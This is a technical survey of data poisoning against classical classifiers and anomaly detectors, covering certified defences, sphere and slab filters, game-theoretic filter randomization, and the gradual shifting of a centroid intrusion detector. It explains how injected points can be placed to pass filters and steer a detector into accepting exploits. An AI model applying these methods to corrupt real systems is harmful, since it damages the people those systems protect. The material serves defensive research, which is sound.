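Suciu and colleagues used the framework to test StingRay, a targeted poisoning attack. The attacker can't choose the labels of his injected examples, keeps them similar to existing training data, and tries not to cause errors on anything but the target. Suciu and colleagues report that StingRay was effective on four classification tasks, even for several kinds of weaker attacker. An earlier evasion attack became less effective under the same kinds of limits. An attacker who lacks some information may therefore still be dangerous, but a company can't judge how dangerous from an experiment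 in which the attacker had all of it.

### Knowledge and the mass cap

Most of the FAIL framework concerns the attacker's knowledge, but leverage concerns his capacity. It is a location constraint, which limits where in the input space he can place his points. Suciu and colleagues separately list the maximum number of injected points, and the maximum number of queries in an evasion attack, as budget constraints. Better knowledge does not loosen any of these limits. Under a cap of 30, an attacker who knows the filter perfectly can still inject only 30 messages, but he can put each of them where it has the most effect.

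Suppose a filter labels a message spam if a single measurement x is above a threshold, and training picks the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes. The clean training data contains 1,000 messages, spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. Messages below 0.5 are legitimate and those above are spam, so without the attack the threshold is 0.5. The attacker can inject 30 messages, all labelled legitimate.

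If the attacker puts all 30 messages at x = 0.529, moving the threshold just past them adds 29 mistakes on clean spam and removes 30 on his own messages. The learner moves it, so the filter now wrongly lets through 2.9% of clean mail. At x = 0.6, moving the threshold would add 100 mistakes to remove 30, so the learner leaves it alone and the attack fails. An attacker who puts all 30 at one random position between 0 and 1 has a 3% chance of moving the threshold, and the average damage is about 0.045 percentage points. Knowing where to put the messages makes the attack about 60 times as harmful, but the damage is still within the 3-point bound.

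The attacker could not have found this position with label queries alone. They would show that the boundary is at 0.5, but he also has to know how densely the clean messages lie beyond it. If there were 2,000 of them instead of 1,000, his messages at 0.529 would have no effect.

Exact knowledge of the boundary matters less against the hinge loss if the attacker can place points anywhere. In the example with D = 2,000, he only had to know which direction led towards spam and place points far enough in that direction. If the company rejects messages beyond a certain distance, he can no longer make up for poor information by placing points farther out, so precise knowledge of the boundary and the clean data becomes more valuable.

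## Filters that limit where injected points can lie

A company training a spam classifier can use a filter to limit where its training points lie. It chooses a region that holds most of the clean mass, say 95%, and discards every message outside that region before training.

An attacker who knows the region will put his messages inside it. The best places are usually just inside the edge, because under the hinge loss a message farther out can have more influence on the classifier. The filter limits the effect of each injected message but doesn't reduce the number of them, and it slightly raises their share of the training data. If it discards 50 of the 1,000 clean messages and none of the 30 injected ones, that share rises from 2.91% to 3.06%.

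### Spheres and slabs

Two common filters use the centre of each class, which is the mean of all the inputs with that label. Write μ for the centre of the class that an example's label assigns it to, and μ′ for the centre of the other class. A sphere filter keeps an input x if

‖x − μ‖ ≤ r,

where the left side is the straight-line distance from x to the centre. A slab filter considers only the direction from one centre to the other, and keeps x if

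|(x − μ)·(μ − μ′)| ≤ s.

The left side is the distance from x to its centre along the line between the centres, multiplied by the distance between the centres.

Suppose the classifier counts two words, and the spam centre is at (8, 2) and the legitimate centre at (2, 2). The sphere filter keeps points within 6 units of the centre of their labelled class. The slab filter keeps points within 4 units of that centre, measured only along the line between the two centres. If a message with counts (8, 60) is labelled spam, it passes the slab filter because only its second count is unusual, but the sphere filter removes it. A message with counts (3, 2) and the same label is 5 units from the spam centre, so it passes the sphere filter. The slab filter removes it because all 5 units are along the line, which puts it close to the legitimate centre.

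Because both rules depend on the label, they can catch a mislabelled message even if its text is ordinary, but only when the two classes are far apart compared with the size of the permitted regions.

### A certificate against every attack that passes the filter

Testing a filter against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) instead derives an approximate upper bound on the damage from any attack. The learner discards all points outside a feasible set F, then minimizes the hinge loss or a similar convex loss on the rest. The attacker knows the clean training data and the learner's whole procedure, and can add points but not change existing ones.

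Let ρ be the injection ratio, L(h) the average loss of a classifier h on the clean training messages, and ĥ the classifier that the learner ends up with. The core of the argument resembles the earlier derivation for the 0-1 loss:

1. The total loss of ĥ on the clean messages is at most its total loss on the clean and injected messages together, because no loss is negative.
2. That combined loss is at most the combined loss of any other classifier h, because training minimizes it.
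3. The loss of h on each injected message is at most the largest loss that h has anywhere in F.

Dividing by the number of clean messages gives

L(ĥ) ≤ L(h) + ρ · max ℓ(h, z),

where ℓ(h, z) is the loss of h on a labelled message z, and the maximum is over all z in F. This holds for every h, so the company can search for the h that makes the right side smallest.

With the 0-1 loss, the maximum is at most 1, and the formula reduces to the earlier bound of ρ, or ε/(1 − ε), above the best classifier's error. The hinge loss has no upper limit, so the bound is useless without the filter, which keeps the maximum finite.

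The one-feature classifier shows how the bound depends on the filter. All clean spam has x = +1, all clean legitimate mail has x = −1, and the score is wx. The company keeps only messages within a distance R of their class centre. The worst message labelled legitimate that can pass the filter lies at x = R − 1. With w = 1, its hinge loss is R, while the clean messages have no loss. For 30 injected messages per 1,000 clean ones, the bound is therefore 0.03R. A misclassified message has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a radius of 2 guarantees an error of at most 6%, and a radius of 10 guarantees at most 30%.

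The actual damage in this example is zero for both radii. The learner keeps w = 1 and incurs a loss on the attacker's messages. Step 1 of the argument counts that loss as if it were loss on clean mail. The bound is tight only if the learner fits the injected messages well.

Steinhardt and colleagues compute the bound with an algorithm that also produces an attack. Starting with some classifier, the algorithm repeatedly finds the point in F where the current classifier has the largest loss, adds that point to a list, and adjusts the classifier to do better on it. It takes one step for each point the attacker has. The final list is a candidate attack, and the smallest value of the right side over all steps is the upper bound. For a convex loss, they prove that the bound and the training loss the attack causes approach each other as the number of steps grows. So if the bound on training loss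 is high, the company also has an attack that nearly reaches it.

### The certificate's two assumptions

The derivation bounds the loss on clean training messages, but the company cares about the loss on future mail. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore assume that the two losses are close. They argue that a company with enough data can keep them close by limiting the size of the classifier's weights.

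They also assume that the filter discards no important clean data. The derivation has the learner train on all the clean messages, but in practice it trains only on those inside F. This difference is harmless if the discarded messages resemble others that remain, but not if the filter removes all the mail of the customer who writes in Portuguese. That failure would barely affect the certificate or the average test error.

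The company also needs clean data to compute the certificate, but if its training set were guaranteed to be clean, it would not need a filter. Steinhardt and colleagues intend the method for the design stage, when a developer can compare filters on datasets known to be clean. The method gives no guarantee for a deployed classifier. The bound also does not cover neural networks. Their loss is not convex, so an attacker might steer training into a poor solution that is not the minimum.

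### Images resist and film reviews do not

In their first experiments, Steinhardt and colleagues gave the learner a sphere and slab filter built around the true class centres. No real company knows these centres, but if an attack beats this filter, one built without them is unlikely to do better. They trained support vector machines on MNIST-1-7, which has 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, which has 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish.

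Even with 30 injected points for every 100 clean ones, none of the attacks tested raised the test error above 4% on either dataset. The certified upper bounds on the error were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. These limits are much lower than the mass cap alone could give, since at the same injection ratio the bound for an ideal learner that minimizes the 0-1 loss allows 30 percentage points of damage. A location constraint can therefore add a lot of protection when the classes are well separated.

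Most of the attack's points clustered tightly around a single position on the edge of the feasible set. Copies of clean points with the opposite label did much less harm. In earlier experiments by Paudice and colleagues, random label flips were more effective against a filter than optimized points, but those points were optimized without regard to the filter. An attacker who accounts for the filter can do better than either.

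The same filter gave little protection to IMDB, a collection of 25,000 film reviews that a classifier labels positive or negative. Three injected reviews for every 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. Each injected review had to have whole-number word counts, which made effective points harder to find. The attack fell well short of the upper bound, so a better one may exist.

Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of irrelevant features. The IMDB classifier used 89,527 distinct words, most of which are little help in telling whether a review is positive. If clean messages vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 10,000 irrelevant features, their typical distance from the centre is √10,000 × 0.1 = 10, so a sphere filter needs a radius of about 10 to keep even half of them. An attacker can then write a message that is average in every feature but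 one and differs from the average by about 10 in that one, where clean messages vary by only 0.1. A slab filter prevents this only along the line between the centres.

### When the attacker helps to draw the region

A real company has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain injected points, so an attacker can use those points to shift the filter as well as the classifier.

Suppose the company has 500 clean spam messages and 500 clean legitimate ones, and uses a sphere filter with a fixed radius R. The attacker injects 300 messages labelled spam, all at one point, a distance z from the true spam centre. They make up 37.5% of the spam class, so the computed centre moves 37.5% of the way towards them. They are then 0.625z from the computed centre, so they pass the filter if z is at most 1.6R. If the attacker injected only 30 messages, they could lie at most 1.06R from the true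 centre.

The slab filter can fail more badly because its direction depends on both class centres. When the attacker shifts one centre sideways, the line between the centres turns, and the slab turns with it. In the MNIST attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, the attacker could therefore place nearly all the injected points far beyond the centre of the opposite class, well outside the original feasible set.

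| Dataset | Class centres used by the filter | Injected points per 100 clean | Error before the attack | Error after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | 30 | 1% | At most 4% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Computed from poisoned data | 30 | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | True | 30 | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | Computed from poisoned data | 30 | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB | True | 3 | 12% | 23% |

Steinhardt and colleagues simplified the search for these attacks by showing that the attacker needs at most four distinct positions, two in each class. The hinge loss is linear wherever it is positive, so the attacker can move two injected points with the same label and positive loss to their midpoint without changing their average loss or the class centre. The midpoint also passes the filter, because the permitted region is convex. The attacker can merge points with the same label and zero loss in the same way. These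 points do not harm the classifier directly, but they can help move the class centre.

With no more than 5 injected points per 100 clean ones, the worst training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12, so the dataset was still fairly safe. A cap on injected mass therefore protects the filter's own estimates. Without one, a company cannot rely on a filter region computed from its training data.

### Attacks built to pass five filters

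In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters that a company could run. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of points in each class, and the attacker added 3 points for every 100 clean ones.

| Filter | Which points it removes |
|---|---|
| Sphere | Those farthest from the centre of their class |
| Slab | Those farthest from it along the line between the centres |
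| Loss | Those that a classifier trained on all the data fits worst |
| Singular-value decomposition | Those that the data's main directions of variation describe poorly |
| Nearest neighbours | Those farthest from their closest neighbours |

The attacks place the injected points close together, so each has near neighbours, as in the earlier example of 30 nearly identical messages. A large enough cluster can also create one of the main directions of variation in the data, in which case the fourth filter treats the cluster as normal.

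The loss filter has a similar weakness. In the earlier example with one message at x = 2,000, the learner fitted that message perfectly and had a loss of about 1 on every clean message. A filter that then removed the points with the highest loss would discard clean messages and keep the attacker's.

The attacker also treats the filters as constraints when searching for harmful points. This search takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to work out how the learner would respond to every choice. Koh and colleagues used three approximations. The first estimates how a small change to an injected point would alter the trained classifier. In the second, the attacker starts from a classifier that does badly on clean data and looks for injected points that would make the learner choose it. The third builds on the algorithm behind the 2017 certificate.

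On the Enron spam dataset, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24%, and on IMDB from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that were not designed around the filters failed against them. The new attacks had weaker effects on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, in line with the earlier results.

The cap on injected mass guarantees that an ideal learner, which minimizes the 0-1 loss on unlimited data, would lose at most 3 percentage points of accuracy at this injection ratio. The Enron classifier, which was trained with an unbounded loss, lost 21 points even though the filters discarded 5% of each class.

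### Which data distributions resist

The contrast between images and text suggests that some datasets are hard to poison whatever the company does. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, by Fnu Suya and colleagues, investigates which properties make them hard to poison. It criticizes the evaluations in both papers by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang for generating some invalid injected points, and repeats the comparison on a wider range of datasets.

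Suya and colleagues first consider a classifier with a single feature. The two classes, spam and legitimate mail, are equally common and have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. The attacker can put points anywhere between −u and u. The researchers prove that the best attack puts points only at −u and u, with spam labels at the end nearer the legitimate mail and legitimate labels at the other. Depending on the parameters, this attack either shifts the classifier's boundary or reverses its predictions. If the class centres are three standard deviations apart, a reversal raises the error from 6.7% to 93.3%.

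The condition for a reversal is simple if the classes have almost no spread and their centres are at −γ and +γ, with γ at least 1. A classifier that keeps the right direction has a loss of 1 + u on every injected point, or ρ(1 + u) per clean point. One that reverses has an average loss of 1 + γ on the clean points and none on the injected ones. The learner therefore reverses when

ρ(1 + u) > 1 + γ.

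For ρ = 0.03 and γ = 1, the attacker needs u to be above about 66, or about 132 if the centres are three times as far apart. The theorem restricts the classifier's weight to +1 or −1, which makes it harder to poison than a real classifier. In the same situation, a classifier that can shrink its weight fails at a distance of about 33, as the earlier hinge-loss example showed.

For data with many features, Suya and colleagues measure distances along the direction of the clean classifier's weights. They compare the distance between the class means with the spread within the classes and with the width of the region where the attacker may place points. The table shows their results for support vector machines with 3 injected points per 100 clean ones and no filter. "Filtered Enron" is the Enron data without the 3% of messages closest to the decision boundary, and Adult is a census dataset.

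| Dataset | Error before the attack | Increase in percentage points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ width of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

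Both ratios are high for the datasets that resist poisoning and very low for Enron. The error before the attack is a poor predictor of vulnerability, since Adult has the highest initial error but resists well, while Filtered Enron has the lowest and is the easiest to poison. The ratios don't rank the datasets perfectly either. Dogfish suffers more than MNIST 4–9 despite a higher ratio of separation to spread. Suya and colleagues describe the relationship as a correlation, and it is based on only seven datasets, five of which come from two sources. The error increases also come from the best attacks known, so better attacks could still be found for the datasets that seem safe.

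In this analysis, a filter helps by narrowing the region open to the attacker, which raises the last ratio in the table. When Suya and colleagues added a sphere and slab filter to Enron, that ratio rose from 0.01 to 0.11. The attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without the filter. The filter made the region about a tenth as wide but reduced the increase in error by only about a fifth. The ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18, and a filter of this kind can do little about classes that overlap so heavily.

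A company may gain more from better features. In another experiment, Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from neural networks at different stages of training. As the networks improved, both ratios rose and the damage fell, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the damage. The networks had learned from clean data, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who can also poison the features.

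### A game over the filter's radius

In all of these experiments the attacker knew the filter. Ou and Samavi ask what happens if the company and the attacker choose at the same time. The company picks a radius θ and removes every point farther than θ from the centre of the clean data. The attacker has N points and decides how many to place at each distance from the centre.

Let E(r, n) be the harm from n injected points at distance r, if they survive the filter. It grows with r. Let Γ(θ) be the harm from the genuine points that the filter removes, which grows as θ shrinks. The attacker's payoff is

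the sum of E(r, n) over all groups with r ≤ θ, plus Γ(θ).

The company's payoff is the negative of this, so the game is zero-sum. The attacker gains from the company's lost data even though he didn't remove it.

Each side's best response follows from these payoffs. Injected points at distances below some threshold Tₐ don't benefit the attacker. If the filter's radius is larger than Tₐ, his best response is to put all N points exactly at the radius, where they survive and do the most harm. If the radius is smaller, no placement benefits him, so he can put his points anywhere beyond Tₐ.

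Beyond some distance T_d, removing a group of injected points helps the company more than losing genuine data hurts it. The company should set its radius just inside the nearest group beyond T_d. If all the injected points lie closer in than T_d, the company should stop filtering.

These responses form a cycle. The attacker places his points at the filter's edge, the company tightens the filter slightly and removes them all, and he moves to the new edge. Eventually the filter does more harm than good, so the company drops it and the attacker places his points far out again.

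### Whether a pure equilibrium can exist

Ou and Samavi claim in their abstract to prove that this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but their formal proposition states only that one is "very unlikely to exist". The exception, which they call very rare, is when Tₐ and T_d are equal, with the filter set at that distance and the attacker's nearest points a tiny step outside it.

If distances vary continuously and every loosening of the filter keeps more genuine mail, even the exception disappears. If the radius is larger than Tₐ, the attacker's points are at the edge, and the company can remove them all by tightening the filter slightly, losing almost no additional genuine mail. If the radius is Tₐ or smaller, all the harmful points lie outside the filter, with a gap between the radius and the nearest of them. The company can then extend the radius partway into the gap, which keeps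 more genuine mail and still excludes every harmful point. The company can do better in both cases, so there is no equilibrium, and the abstract's claim is correct.

The continuity assumption matters because an equilibrium can easily exist if the company has only a few filter settings. The following table uses invented figures, in percentage points of error. A strict filter adds 2 points of error and a medium filter adds 1. An attack that gets past the filter adds 5 points from a medium distance and 9 from far out. The medium filter lets through injected points at the medium distance.

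| | Attacker at medium distance | Attacker far out |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 2 | 2 |
| Medium filter | 6 | 1 |
| No filter | 5 | 9 |

If the company uses the strict filter and the attacker chooses the medium distance, neither can gain by switching. The company would lose 6 or 5 instead of 2, and the attacker gets 2 at any distance. This is a pure equilibrium, and it survives small changes to the numbers. The equilibrium disappears if the company loses 5.5 points by using the strict filter, because it would then rather accept the attack at medium distance. So whether a pure equilibrium exists depends on how finely the company can adjust the filter and how much it loses by filtering strictly. Real training sets are finite, so the loss from filtering does change in steps, but with thousands of messages the steps are small and the continuous version is probably the better description.

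### Randomizing the radius

Ou and Samavi prove that the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The company draws its filter radius at random from several values, and the attacker knows the probabilities but not the draw. Let S(r) be the probability that the radius is at least r, which is the chance that a point at distance r survives. If E(r) is the harm from a surviving point at that distance, the expected harm from placing a point there is E(r)S(r). In equilibrium, this product must be the same at every radius the company uses.

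If the products were unequal, the attacker would avoid the radii where he expects to gain less. The company could then loosen the filter at one of those radii until the products were equal, which would keep more genuine mail without giving the attacker a better option. A strategy that can be improved this way is not an equilibrium.

Suppose the company considers only two filter radii, 5 and 10. If the attacker's 30 messages survive the filter, they do 4 points of harm at distance 5 and 8 points at distance 10. Messages at distance 5 survive under either radius, but messages at distance 10 survive only under the larger one. The company therefore uses each radius with probability 1/2, which makes the expected harm 4 points at either distance.

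Suppose that losing genuine data to the filter adds 2 points of loss at radius 5 and 0.5 at radius 10. If the attacker knows the radius, the total loss is 6 points for a company that always uses 5, and 8.5 for one that always uses 10. With the random choice, it is 4 + 1.25 = 5.25 points. Randomizing limits the attack to the same 4 points as the strict filter, but the company loses the extra genuine data only half of the time. The improvement over always using radius 5 comes entirely from the genuine data the company keeps, so randomizing helps little when strict filtering does almost no harm.

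Ou and Samavi's algorithm extends this to any fixed number of radii. It sets the probabilities to satisfy the equalizing condition, adds the harm at the smallest radius to the average cost of lost data, and adjusts the radii to reduce the total.

### The test on Spambase

They tested the method on the 4,601 messages in Spambase, using 3,220 for training and 1,381 for testing. The classifier was a support vector machine, and the attacker controlled 20% of the training data. They first measured accuracy under a range of fixed filters, placing the injected points at the edge of each. They used these results to estimate the functions E and Γ, and then ran their algorithm. The radii below are given as the percentage of points the filter removes.

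| Number of radii | Share of points removed (probability) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% (51.2%), 15.7% (48.8%) | 85.6% |
| 3 | 5.8% (33.3%), 9.4% (33.3%), 16.3% (33.4%) | 86.1% |

Ou and Samavi report that both mixtures were more accurate than every fixed filter they tried. They plot the fixed filters' accuracies but don't give the numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Using four or five radii did not clearly improve on three. The difference in accuracy between two radii and three is about seven test messages, too few to show that the third radius helps.

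The probabilities also fit the theory poorly. With two radii, a point at the 15.7% edge always survives and one at the 5.8% edge survives 51.2% of the time. The equalizing condition then implies that a surviving point at the inner edge does 51% as much harm as one at the outer edge. With three radii, the same calculation gives 50% at the 9.4% edge and 33% at the 16.3% edge. Harm would therefore hardly change between the 9.4% and 15.7% edges, then drop by a third between 15.7% and 16.3%. A smooth curve would not do this, so either the estimates of harm differed between the two runs or at least one of the mixtures is not close to an equilibrium.

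The test also uses the company's own estimates to decide which attack is best. Ou and Samavi acknowledge that they took E and Γ from the experiments with fixed filters. The model adds up the harm from groups of points at different distances. In the earlier examples with a threshold or a single weight, however, an attack did nothing until it was strong enough to move the classifier. An attacker who computed his points against the actual mixture might do more damage than the table shows.

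Finally, the model measures every distance from the centre of the clean data, which the company doesn't know. Ou and Samavi argue that the attacker can't move the estimated centre far if the company uses something like a median and injected points are a small proportion of the data. But 20% is a fairly large proportion, and if Spambase's 57 features were independent and bell-shaped, the attacker could use it to move the median of each by about 0.32 standard deviations. Together these shifts would move the centre by 2.4 standard deviations, about a third of the typical distance between a clean message and the centre. The filter would then be too loose in the direction of the shift and too strict in the opposite direction, and the error could grow if the company recomputed the centre each time it retrained.

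## Injection into a stream of data, with and without a cap

If a company keeps recomputing the centre of its filter, an attacker can move it step by step. Each injected point only has to pass the current filter, and each one that passes shifts the filter so that the next can lie slightly farther out. An attacker who supplies the whole stream can move the centre as far as he likes. If he supplies only a limited share, the clean data pull the centre back, and beyond a certain distance this pull offsets the effect of his points.

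### A detector that learns from what it accepts

Suppose the company also monitors the requests that arrive at its web server and wants to stop unusual ones, which may be attempts to break in. It turns each request into a point x, for instance by counting short sequences of characters. It starts with n requests known to be harmless and computes their mean, c. The detector accepts a new request if

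‖x − c‖ ≤ r

and raises an alarm otherwise. The accepted requests therefore lie in a ball of radius r around c. Normal traffic changes over time, so the detector updates the centre after every request it accepts. It learns nothing from requests it rejects. The radius stays fixed, and staff adjust it by hand if there are too many alarms.

In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (2019), Joseph, Nelson and colleagues trace this problem to the design of virus and intrusion detectors. They credit the first analysis to Blaine Nelson in 2005 and to Nelson and Anthony Joseph in 2006. Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov extended that analysis in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*.

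The attacker has a harmful request A that the detector currently rejects. He can send his own requests but cannot alter anyone else's, and he knows the current centre. Kloft and Laskov consider this knowledge realistic, because anyone who observes the same traffic can compute nearly the same centre.

### The greedy attack

If the mean covers m points including the new one, accepting x moves the centre by (x − c)/m. Let a be the direction from the centre to A, as a vector of length 1. The attacker's progress is the part of the movement that lies along a, which is

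(x − c)·a / m.

An accepted point is at most r from the centre, so this progress is at most r/m. The attacker reaches this maximum only by injecting x = c + ra, the point on the edge of the ball in the direction of A.

After each update, the attacker repeats the calculation from the new centre, and he eventually sends points that the original detector would have rejected. The size of his largest possible step doesn't depend on where the centre is, so taking the largest step now doesn't make later steps smaller. For this detector, the greedy attack is therefore also the best attack over the whole sequence.

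Let D be the distance, in radii, that the centre has moved towards A. If A starts 1.5 radii from the centre, it is half a radius outside the ball, so the attack succeeds once D reaches 0.5.

### Unlimited memory and a sliding window

A detector that remembers every accepted point becomes harder to move as points accumulate. The k-th injected point moves the centre by 1/(n + k) radii, so after i injected points

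D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

To reach a displacement of D, the attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance.

Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential growth for a detector that retrains in rounds. The ball stays still within a round, so the attacker puts a whole batch of points at the same place on its edge. Suppose the detector has 1,000 clean points and the attacker adds 1,000. If the detector retrains once, after all the attacker's points have arrived, the centre moves 0.5 radii. If it retrains twice, the attacker does best by sending 414 points and then 586, which moves the centre 0.59 radii. If it retrains after every point, the centre moves 0.69 radii. Frequent retraining helps the attacker somewhat, but the number of points needed still grows at least exponentially with the distance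 the centre moves.

Kloft and Laskov confirm the result with a different proof but point out that a detector with unlimited memory is of little practical use. It becomes as slow to follow genuine changes in traffic as it is to follow the attacker. A practical detector keeps a window of n points and drops one whenever it accepts another. In the simplest version it removes a copy of the current mean, and the update is

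c ← c + (x − c)/n.

Every injected point now moves the centre by 1/n radii, however many came before, so D = i/n. The table compares the two detectors for n = 1,000.

| Displacement in radii | Injected points needed, unlimited memory | Injected points needed, window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

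Other rules for dropping points don't help. If the detector drops a point at random, the dropped point lies at the centre on average, so the expected displacement is again i/n. Dropping the oldest point is worse, because the oldest points are at first clean ones near the original centre, behind the moving centre, and removing one pushes the centre further forward. The average step is then (1 + D)/n radii, so n injected points move the centre by about e − 1, or 1.7 radii, instead of 1.

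A more promising rule drops the point nearest to the new one, which should keep the window varied. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, a greedy attack on this rule still caused a displacement that grew linearly with the number of injected points. The simulations used a window of 100 points from a bell-shaped distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions. In few dimensions the displacement grew about as fast as with unlimited memory, but in many dimensions it grew faster than i/n. Points in high-dimensional space lie far apart, so even the nearest point may be a long way behind the one that replaces it.

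### The balance point under a cap

In all these cases, the attacker supplies every new point. Now let ν be the probability that an arriving point is his, which is the same quantity as the contamination share ε. The other points come from the clean distribution, whose mean is the original centre. We assume for now that the detector accepts all clean points, even after the centre has moved.

When the centre has moved D radii, an injected point pushes it forward by 1/n radii. A clean point pulls it back by D/n on average, because clean points lie D radii behind it on average. The expected change per arrival is therefore

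(ν − (1 − ν)D)/n.

This is positive while D is small and reaches zero at

D = ν/(1 − ν).

At ν = 0.1 the balance point is 0.11 radii, so an attacker who supplies a tenth of the traffic cannot push the expected displacement beyond that, however long the attack lasts. The expression for the balance point is the same as in the bound on an ideal learner's excess error, but here it measures a distance in radii and applies to a detector built on the mean. The mean is vulnerable to distant points, but the ball excludes them, so the ball and the cap on the attacker's share of traffic together bound the displacement.

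With ν = 0.1 and a large window of n points, the centre covers about 59% of the distance to the balance point in the first n arrivals and 99% in the first 5n. Random variation around this path shrinks as the window grows. A detector with unlimited memory has the same balance point but takes longer to reach it.

| Attacker's share of arrivals | Largest expected displacement, in radii |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 |
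| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |

### When the detector starts to reject clean points

The assumption that the detector accepts all clean points becomes less plausible as the centre moves. The first clean points to fall outside the ball are on the side away from A, and these points would have pulled the centre back the most.

Suppose each request has a single feature, clean values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the centre starts at 0, and r = 1. When the centre has moved to D, the detector rejects every clean value below D − 1. The accepted clean values have a mean of D/2, so on average each pulls the centre back half as hard as before, and there are fewer of them. At ν = 0.1, the balance point is 0.25 radii instead of 0.11. If the attacker's share is above 20%, there is no balance point, and the attacker can drag the ball entirely away from the clean data.

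The same effect reveals the attack. When the centre has moved 0.25 radii, the detector in this example raises a false alarm on about 13% of clean requests. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second limit. If the detector rejects more than a fraction α of clean points, the company restores the original centre and the attacker has to start again.

With that rule in force, the detector rejects at most a share α of the clean points. No clean point lies more than one radius from the original centre, so losing these points shifts the average pull of the clean data forward by at most α radii. The remaining clean points have at least 1 − α of their former weight. The balance point is therefore at most

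(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν = 0.1 and α = 0.005, this is 0.117 radii, close to the original 0.111. The proof also assumes that clean data are symmetric along the direction of attack, so that restoring the centre doesn't itself help the attacker.

To use this rule, the company has to know how many of its alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data, perhaps for a day, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate, and then training the detector on it. Someone still has to determine which rejected requests were harmless. Their analysis also leaves out the possibility that an attacker sends junk to trigger the threshold and stop the detector from learning.

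### Experiments with web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute. They drew 2,950 harmless requests from the recording and added 69 attacks based on 20 known exploits. The detector counted sequences of three bytes.

In the first experiment, the attacker supplied all new data to a detector that kept 250 requests and dropped the one nearest to each new request. Depending on the exploit, the number of points he had to replace before the detector accepted the exploit was between 2% and 35% of the original number. Real requests have to be valid sequences of bytes, so he could not place points exactly where the theory puts them, and the centre moved about half as fast as i/n. He could hide the necessary bytes in a part of the request that the server ignores.

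The attack needs so few points because the exploits lie just outside the ball, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii from its edge. With unlimited memory, the number of injected points needed grows exponentially with distance, but this adds little protection over such short distances. With 1,000 clean points, moving the centre 0.179 radii takes 179 injected points if the detector uses a window and 196 if it has unlimited memory.

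A limited share of the traffic is a much greater obstacle. The share an attacker needs is found by solving ν/(1 − ν) = D for ν, and it ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% for the 20 exploits. Kloft and Laskov checked both ends by simulation. The attack for the nearest exploit failed with 4.5% of the traffic and succeeded with 6%, while the attack for the farthest failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. The formula was therefore accurate for this detector and this traffic, but the experiments covered only one site. A threshold of 0.5% false alarms was high enough not to disturb normal operation.

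### Classifiers that learn one example at a time

The web detector learns without labels. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied a linear classifier that receives labelled examples in sequence and adjusts its weights after each. It uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)), a smooth relative of the hinge loss, with the label y and the score s as before. For an example with input x, the weights θ change by

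θ ← θ + η · yx / (1 + e^(ys)),

where η sets the size of the step. Every example moves the weights in the direction yx. An attacker who wants the classifier to end up with particular weights θ* can inject examples that point from the current weights towards θ*, much as the attacker on the web detector sends points that lie towards A.

Wang and colleagues first consider an attacker who knows the whole clean stream, can insert a limited number of examples anywhere in it, and cares only about the final weights. They compare four defences, each of which restricts the examples the classifier learns from.

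The weakest defense rejects any input whose length ‖x‖ exceeds a limit R. Inputs can still point in any direction, so the attacker can reach any target θ*. Each halving of the remaining distance to θ* takes at most a fixed number of examples. Lowering R raises that number, but the defense then also rejects clean examples.

Wang and colleagues call the second defence a labelling oracle. The attacker supplies only the input, and someone else labels it. Suppose there is one feature and the true label is the sign of x. For a correctly labelled example, yx is always positive, so every step raises the weight. If the weight starts at zero, no number of injected examples can make it negative. With more features, correct labels may block some directions and leave others open. Wang and colleagues prove that the attack is fast if the permitted vectors yx include arbitrarily short ones that point towards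 the target. They also prove that it is impossible if all the permitted vectors lie in a convex region that contains no vector in the direction from the starting weights to the target.

The other two defences are the distance filter and the slab filter, which use class centres computed from clean data that the attacker cannot change. Both fail quickly if the permitted region for either class includes the origin, the input whose features are all zero. Short inputs point in every direction from the origin, so the attacker can again steer the weights wherever he likes. If both regions exclude the origin, the filters can make some targets unreachable.

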